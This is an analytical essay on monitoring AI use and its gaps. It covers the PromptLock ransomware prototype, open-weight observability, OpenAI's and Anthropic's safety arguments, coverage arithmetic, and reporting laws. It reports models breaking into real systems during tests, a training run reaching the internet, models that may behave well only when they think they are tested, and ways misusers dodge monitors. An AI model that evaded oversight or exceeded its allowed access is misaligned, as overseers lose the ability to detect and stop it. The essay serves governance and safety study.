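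Watermarks can still be useful, since many people won't bother to remove them. But even a perfect watermark shows only that the model wrote a text, and no one can test for it without access to the text.

A fingerprint identifies a model rather than its output. For example, a developer might train its model to give an odd, fixed answer to a secret nonsense phrase. If a company later sells a supposedly new model, the developer can send it the phrase and check for the odd answer. This could show that the company had built on the developer's model, but the developer could not test a copy that a criminal keeps on a private computer. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat these techniques with some effort, and value them mainly because they make anonymous misuse harder and help to trace a model afterwards.

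### Reports from victims and security firms

Three weeks after the release of gpt-oss, the security company ESET (2025) announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program sent fixed prompts to gpt-oss-20b through Ollama, and the model wrote scripts that searched the victim's files, copied some out and encrypted data. A local model leaves no traffic to an outside API for defenders to track, as Notebookcheck pointed out, and OpenAI would have had no record of the use either.

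ESET nevertheless learned a lot from the sample, including the model's name and the text of the prompts, but it could not tell who had written the program. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explained that doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues had built it as a research prototype. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project*, ESET had found the sample on VirusTotal, a malware analysis site to which it had been uploaded.

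ESET had said from the start that it had seen no real attacks and suspected PromptLock was a proof of concept. The episode is good evidence that gpt-oss can help run ransomware, but not that criminals were using it that way. It also shows that how much an analyst can learn depends on the attacker's design. PromptLock contained its prompts and the model's name, so an analyst could read them. If a criminal had used gpt-oss on their own computer to write an ordinary malicious program, the finished program might contain no trace of the model.

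Victims have even less evidence of a model's use. Someone who loses money to a well-written fraudulent email can report the email and the bank account, but usually can't tell whether an AI model wrote the email, or which model.

### Inference from misuse on the developer's own API

Developers of open models often sell access to closed ones too. Tse and colleagues suggest that a developer can infer what people may be doing with downloaded models from the abuse of comparable closed systems. If OpenAI's investigators find a group automating extortion through the company's API, they can test whether gpt-oss could do the same work and warn likely targets.

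Evidence from API users can reveal a type of misuse but not how common it is. API users have accepted the risk of being monitored, while anyone who expects a ban has a reason to choose an open model instead. The investigators also don't know how many people use gpt-oss, so they couldn't calculate total misuse from the API rate even if gpt-oss users and API users behaved alike.

### What outsiders gain from open weights

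Publishing a model's weights makes its use harder to observe, but it also makes the model much easier for outsiders to study. METR had to review OpenAI's experiments under conditions OpenAI set. Anyone with enough computing power can now fine-tune gpt-oss and measure the result without asking permission. They could not repeat OpenAI's work exactly, because some of its training data is private, but they could test whether a different attack works better.

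Outside tests have continued since the release. In 2026, Cisco tried prompts designed to get past the safeguards of four versions of gpt-oss, including two that OpenAI had later built to classify unsafe content. Researchers can rerun such a test on exactly the same weights a year later if they have downloaded the model, whereas a model behind an API may have changed or disappeared. They can also study an open model's internal activity, as in the earlier work on misaligned fine-tuned models, and read all of its reasoning text.

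Local use also protects privacy. If the accounting firm runs gpt-oss in its office, OpenAI has no 30-day log that a thief could steal or a court could demand. The firm still has to secure its own computer. SentinelLABS warned that if a model server is connected to private documents and left open to the internet, any stranger could use it to summarise them.

Letting outside researchers examine a model's weights is much more useful for finding faults in the model, including faults its developer would rather not discuss, than for finding people who misuse it. Many researchers could examine gpt-oss, for example, and might still not know that somebody had used it to write a fraudulent email.

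### Chinese open models in American companies

Aubakirova and colleagues found that Chinese open models accounted for an average of about 13% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens over a year. Their share started as low as 1.2% and reached nearly 30% in some weeks. More than half of OpenRouter's use came from outside the United States, so these figures do not measure how much American companies relied on such models.

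For an American company that does use one, whether the Chinese developer can read its prompts depends on where the model runs:

| Where the model runs | What the Chinese developer receives | Who else can read the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own servers | Normally nothing | Nobody outside the company |
| An American host's servers | Normally nothing | The host |
| The Chinese developer's API | The whole request | Any gateway in between |

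The word "normally" allows for mistakes and for what the model does with its tools. In the routing error at Novita described earlier, requests meant for one company went to MiniMax for months. An agent with web access could also send data out if its training had made it do so. A company that runs the model itself can guard against this by restricting outgoing connections.

An American company that moves from Claude to a Chinese open model on its own servers may therefore reveal less to any outside developer than before. Anthropic can also no longer notice that someone has stolen the company's key or that an agent is behaving oddly, so the company has to look for these problems itself.

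Replacing a Chinese model with an American one could reduce the risk that the developer had trained something harmful into the model. But it would not make the model's use easier to monitor, because OpenAI receives no more data from a downloaded copy of gpt-oss than Alibaba does from a downloaded copy of Qwen.

### Planning a release without reliable monitoring

The most direct attempt to manage these risks is a framework published in November 2026 by Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI, a safety and governance organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models. They call monitoring after an open release "methodologically underdeveloped" and say that indirect signals do not close the gap. This admission is more credible because Z.AI has an interest in defending open weights.

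They suggest sorting models into three zones:

| Zone | Decision |
|---|---|
| Green | Publish the weights, with basic safety measures |
| Yellow | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | Suspend the release |

The developer has to judge the most dangerous version of the model that a well-resourced group could make from the weights, so a model can fall into a stricter zone than if the developer hosted it. If the developer realises after publishing the weights that the model belongs in the red zone, it can only ask hosts, download sites and others to limit the damage.

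Releasing a model in stages can give developers some of the information they lose once the weights are public. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then offered wider access, including an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. While a model is available only through an API, the developer can look for misuse that its tests missed, though it would not see misuse by attackers who wait for the weights.

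Tse and colleagues also emphasize filtering dangerous material out of the training data, because an ability the model never learned has to be taught rather than restored. The results depend on how thorough the filtering is. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that this had no substantial effect on the model's biology scores.

Toh and Jain would go further and keep the most capable models closed. They propose three tiers, which regulators or safety institutes would administer:

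- *AI for Learning* covers models of deliberately limited ability. Anyone could use them anonymously, and developers could publish the weights.
- *AI for Exploration* covers more capable models for research and business. Users would register, and controls would tighten as the models became more capable.
- *Full-Scale Frontier AI* covers the most capable models. Nobody could download them publicly, and approved organisations would use them with identity checks, logs and the possibility of losing access.

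A model's tier would depend on its general capability, how independently it acts, the possible consequences in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The model would fall into the highest tier that any of these factors indicated.

Tiered access would preserve monitoring where a mistake could do the most harm. Its main weakness is that nearly every country with a leading developer would have to take part. If one developer published a comparable model, attackers could download it, while law-abiding researchers and companies elsewhere would still face the restrictions. Tiered access would also leave a few companies in control of the most capable models, and outsiders could no longer check those companies' claims by examining the weights.

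The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024. Toh and Jain recount that its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions but recommended building the capacity to monitor risks and act if they grew. That advice is hard to follow now because download counts, scans for open servers and malware samples, even together, don't give a government a reliable estimate of how often people use open models to cause harm.

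## Safety arguments and reporting laws that rely on monitoring

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI developers have started to make such arguments before they release a model, and many of the arguments rely on monitoring. Monitoring can help a developer notice and block attacks. It can also provide evidence of how often a model misbehaves, for example over months of ordinary use. Monitoring can block attacks only on the surfaces that the developer can watch, but evidence from one surface may still be informative about another if the model behaves the same way on both.

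OpenAI now uses safety cases, but in September 2026 it called them an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The company acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

### OpenAI's four layers of protection

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, explains how the company moves a model from research to use by its own staff and then to release. OpenAI combines several layers of protection so that the others can limit the harm if one fails. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes the four layers, which depend on traffic to different degrees:

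| Layer | What OpenAI needs to see | Where OpenAI cannot apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment (training the model to behave as intended) | Nothing during use | Copies that other people have retrained |
| Security and sandboxing (limiting what the model can reach) | Nothing during use | Machines that other people run |
| Blocking safeguards | Each request and answer | Downloaded models, and clouds where the host runs the classifiers |
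| Monitoring and response | Requests, often linked over time | Downloaded models, and records that only a host or customer can read |

OpenAI says it monitors its frontier models "across most internal and external deployment settings". Those settings may not account for most use, or for most misuse. A company with ten settings could monitor nine while most attackers used the tenth. The statement also covers only frontier models, so it could be true even if OpenAI monitored no use of gpt-oss.

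After OpenAI releases a model, its AI agents and human reviewers look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or distillation, and for misbehaviour by the model itself. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI considers it an advantage that they can combine evidence from several accounts. The agents and reviewers have the text from ChatGPT and from API customers on the default settings, but not from a bank that stores its own monitoring records or from the OpenAI models that Microsoft runs.

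A developer has more access to its internal use of its models than to use on any other surface. But METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that OpenAI had not been monitoring some of its training runs. The company now monitors all frontier reinforcement learning runs, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

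### What Anthropic's risk report assumes

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on purpose. It first claims that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Many later claims depend on this one, as *AI hallucinating misleading information* explains. Anthropic concludes that the risk is low because it has not observed certain kinds of misbehaviour and assumes that a model could not easily have hidden them.

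Finding no fault is stronger evidence of safety when the developer has looked where a fault would appear. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous fault. If the developer's records would reveal the fault 90% of the time, finding nothing reduces the chance to about 1%. If they would reveal it only half the time, the chance falls to about 5%. If the fault appears only on a surface that nobody monitors, the chance is still 10%, however many clean transcripts the developer has from elsewhere.

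Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from most reversible threats within the company "likely to be mitigated". It thinks catastrophic harm from external use is less probable to begin with, but only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered. In two of them, a model undermines research at another AI developer or decisions within a major government. These organisations are some of the customers Anthropic is least able to monitor. A rival developer might have zero data retention (ZDR), and Anthropic has told a court that it cannot read the Defense Department's prompts. Anthropic can test a model for sabotage before delivery, but it would have little chance of detecting sabotage as it happened.

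thezvi also doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem in records it does have. In July 2026 the company searched old transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. A mistake in the test setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that this first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth incident from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other incident as serious.

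According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests ended. A model's misbehaviour could therefore sit unnoticed in the company's files for months. But because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, it could search them again when the first search proved too narrow.

Safeguards can also be switched off for uses of a model that a safety argument assumes they cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026.

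Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the August report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's method but agreed that the risk was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who reviewed the report for METR, say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. They could therefore check Anthropic's reasoning, but not whether its monitors worked as described. Later reviews may go further. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements under which METR will assess OpenAI's monitoring from inside the company, and Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model secretly working against the company.

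### The arithmetic of coverage

Suppose people make 100 attempts to misuse a developer's models. The developer monitors the surfaces where 80 of the attempts take place, and it catches 90% of those. It sees none of the other 20, so it catches 72 attempts in total.

Now suppose that a third of the people on monitored surfaces move to unmonitored ones to avoid being caught. If *m* is the share of attempts that began on monitored surfaces, *c* is the share of monitored attempts that the developer catches, and *d* is the share of monitored users who move away, then:

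share caught = m × c × (1 − d) = 0.8 × 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.48

The developer now catches only 48 out of 100 attempts, though its classifiers are as good as before and its report could still truthfully claim that they catch 90% of monitored attempts.

| Situation | Attempts caught out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 72 |
| A third of monitored users move | 48 |
| A third move, and detection improves to 99% | 53 |
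| A third move, half of them to another developer that also catches 90% | 60 |

Raising detection from 90% to 99% would be a large technical achievement, but if it drove away just one in eleven monitored users, the total would fall back to 72. A developer might see that its classifiers had improved without ever noticing that they had driven users away, because a user who leaves for that reason looks much like one who has lost interest.

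The numbers are only illustrations. A developer can measure how often its classifiers catch test attacks, but it doesn't know which real attacks they missed. The calculation also counts every attempt equally. A person who knows how to run an open-weight model is probably more capable than one who types a plan for a robbery into ChatGPT, so the attempts that move to open-weight models may be the ones that matter most.

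Monitoring can prevent harm without catching anyone, such as when someone avoids it by switching from a leading model to a weaker one that cannot do the task. An attempt can also succeed even after monitors detect it if the response is slow. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got limited internet access and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. As far as anyone has reported, the delay did little damage, but a similar delay might be far too long to stop an agent from copying a hospital's files.

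Monitoring only some of a model's use helps more against misbehaviour by the model than against misuse by people. If a model sometimes deletes files without asking, the developer may discover the fault in ChatGPT and also correct it in the version it sends to cloud companies, without having to catch every case. This works only if the model behaves roughly the same way everywhere. thezvi points out that a model might misbehave only when it is confident that it is not being tested, in which case clean test results would offer little reassurance.

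### Where misusers go

There is good evidence that some users switch accounts or models when a developer obstructs them. In the distillation campaigns described earlier, Alibaba switched to a second group of accounts after Anthropic banned the first, and Zhipu's staff turned to other models when Fable's safeguards interfered with their work. But these companies had money and a strong reason to persist, so their behavior does not show whether a typical fraudster gives up after a ban or signs up with another developer. The one-third in the calculation could therefore be much too high or much too low.

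Capabilities, like users, can move from a monitored model to another one. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that someone could train a second model on a monitored model's answers and then use the copy for cyberattacks that the original would have refused to help with. The requests used to make the copy may look like harmless programming questions. A model's hidden reasoning is especially useful for training a copy. OpenAI reports that automated attacks designed to extract this reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. Protecting the reasoning makes copying harder, but people can still train on the answers.

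*Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) argues that developers should warn each other about misuse through a central reporting system, because banned users can switch to another model or use several at once to avoid detection. The system would cover suspicious patterns and failed attempts as well as attacks that caused harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already share information about distillation, but a central system could include smaller developers and other kinds of misuse.

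Suppose that, in the earlier calculation, half of the people who moved went to a small developer that caught only 30% of their attempts. The total caught would be 52. If warnings from the first developer helped the small one catch 90%, the total would rise to 60. The warnings would not affect the other half, who moved to open-weight models on their own computers and have no account to ban. A shared list would also spread mistakes, so a wrongly banned user would need a way to appeal to all the companies.

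### What developers have to report

The law also requires developers to report some incidents to governments. The EU's code of practice explains how signatories can meet their obligations under the AI Act. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
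| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
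| What starts the clock | Learning that the model was involved | Discovering the incident | Learning of the incident |
| Weights already released | Signatories still watch for incidents, partly through public sources | No separate duty to trace copies | No separate duty to trace copies |
| Customer records the developer cannot read | No general right to read them | No general right to read them | No general right to read them |

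The definition of catastrophic harm in California's SB 53 excludes most of the misuse described in earlier sections. It requires a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The activities of the Changsha group, which targeted about fifty organisations and took student records, would probably not qualify, although they might count as a serious breach under the EU code. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer can report such an incident only if its monitoring is good enough to detect the deception.

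When each of the three deadlines starts depends on what the developer knows. Suppose a thief uses the accounting firm's stolen API key to attack a hospital in the EU, and a patient dies. Under the code, the developer has 10 days to report the death after it learns that its model was involved. If police contact the developer three weeks after the attack, a 30-day log would probably let it confirm the model's involvement. If the firm had ZDR and there were no separate monitoring records, the developer might never be able to confirm this, so the 10-day period might never begin.

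When customers hold the monitoring records, it is less clear what a developer knows. If OpenAI receives an alert marked "cyber misuse, high severity" but cannot read the conversation, it knows that something may have happened but may not know enough to identify a reportable incident. Regulators could sensibly require developers to follow up on such alerts within a fixed time, so that a developer could not avoid reporting an incident by declining to ask the customer about it.

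The American rules on child sexual abuse material have a similar weakness. Online services must report such material when they find it but have no duty to look for it, as de Mello Barreto notes, so they have a reason to look less. Courts have accepted the rules partly because searching is voluntary. If the government required companies to search, the search might count as the government's own and violate the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. What a company finds also depends on what it can see. For example, Meta reports abuse material that it finds on public Facebook feeds but cannot look for it in encrypted WhatsApp messages. An AI developer could likewise reduce the number of incidents it has to report by expanding ZDR or moving its models onto users' devices. Customers have good privacy reasons to want both, so regulators would find it hard to tell whether a company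 was protecting its users or avoiding having to report incidents.

The EU code deals with open weights more directly than the American laws. A developer whose model poses systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm, must report serious incidents whether or not it has published the weights. The code suggests checking police and media reports, software repositories and known malware, and making it easy for users and other companies to report problems. These methods rely on the same kinds of indirect evidence that revealed PromptLock, and they have the same gaps. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, so a hospital or a security researcher could report one that the developer missed.

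A developer can also learn of incidents from people. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI accepts reports from employees and end users as well as from automated monitoring. Reports from people are especially valuable where the company cannot read the traffic, if the person affected knows which model was involved.

Regulators have few ways to check what developers tell them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found that neither the California nor the New York law included an independent way to verify developers' reports. Both states receive confidential risk summaries rather than the underlying test data. California protects whistleblowers, however. It has also sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control".

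Governments could require developers to keep records, not only to report what they discover. de Mello Barreto compares this idea with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires American banks to keep records of customers' identities and transactions. The Supreme Court upheld the act in 1974, partly because the government could not read the records without legal process. People tell chatbots more intimate things than they tell banks, so courts might demand stronger protections for chatbot records. de Mello Barreto suggests automated scans for a few catastrophic dangers, deletion after a fixed period and a ban on using the records for other purposes. Even with these limits, a general duty to keep records would end ZDR in its current form, unless the law allowed customers to hold the records themselves.

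### Main safeguard, supplement or reason to restrict access

One view is that monitoring should be the main safeguard. A major advantage is that a developer doesn't have to foresee every danger, as OpenAI found with its early API. Monitoring also works when nobody fully trusts the model. OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring. That is reasonable on machines the company controls, where it can read the traffic and stop a run, but much less so for a model on a bank's own servers, where it can do neither.

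Others treat monitoring as a supplement to alignment and to limits on what a model can do. Anthropic says that monitoring can catch dangerous actions but does not address why a model took them. A well-aligned model is safer wherever it is used, including where nobody monitors it, and a model that never learned how to make a pathogen cannot easily explain it to anyone. But developers need evidence that the alignment worked, and monitoring provides some of it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists observation of real use alongside fixed tests and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. In one study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this surprising, since one might expect a model to behave better when it knows someone is checking.

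The third view is that a developer should not offer a model on surfaces where it cannot monitor dangerous uses. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule reflected this position until the company relaxed it for some customers. The tiers that Toh and Jain propose would make a similar restriction permanent for the most capable models. Under such a restriction, hospitals and law firms with good reasons for secrecy may lose access to the best models.

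Developers should be stricter when the harm can't be undone. If a model gives bad tax advice where nobody is monitoring it, the user can correct the return once someone notices the error. But if it helps someone release a pathogen, an investigation a month later would save few lives, even if it identified the culprit. A safety case for such irreversible harm should rest on what the model can and will do, and on blocking requests while they are in progress, rather than on reviewing logs afterward. If neither protection holds up against attackers who can change the weights, the developer has a good reason not to publish the weights.
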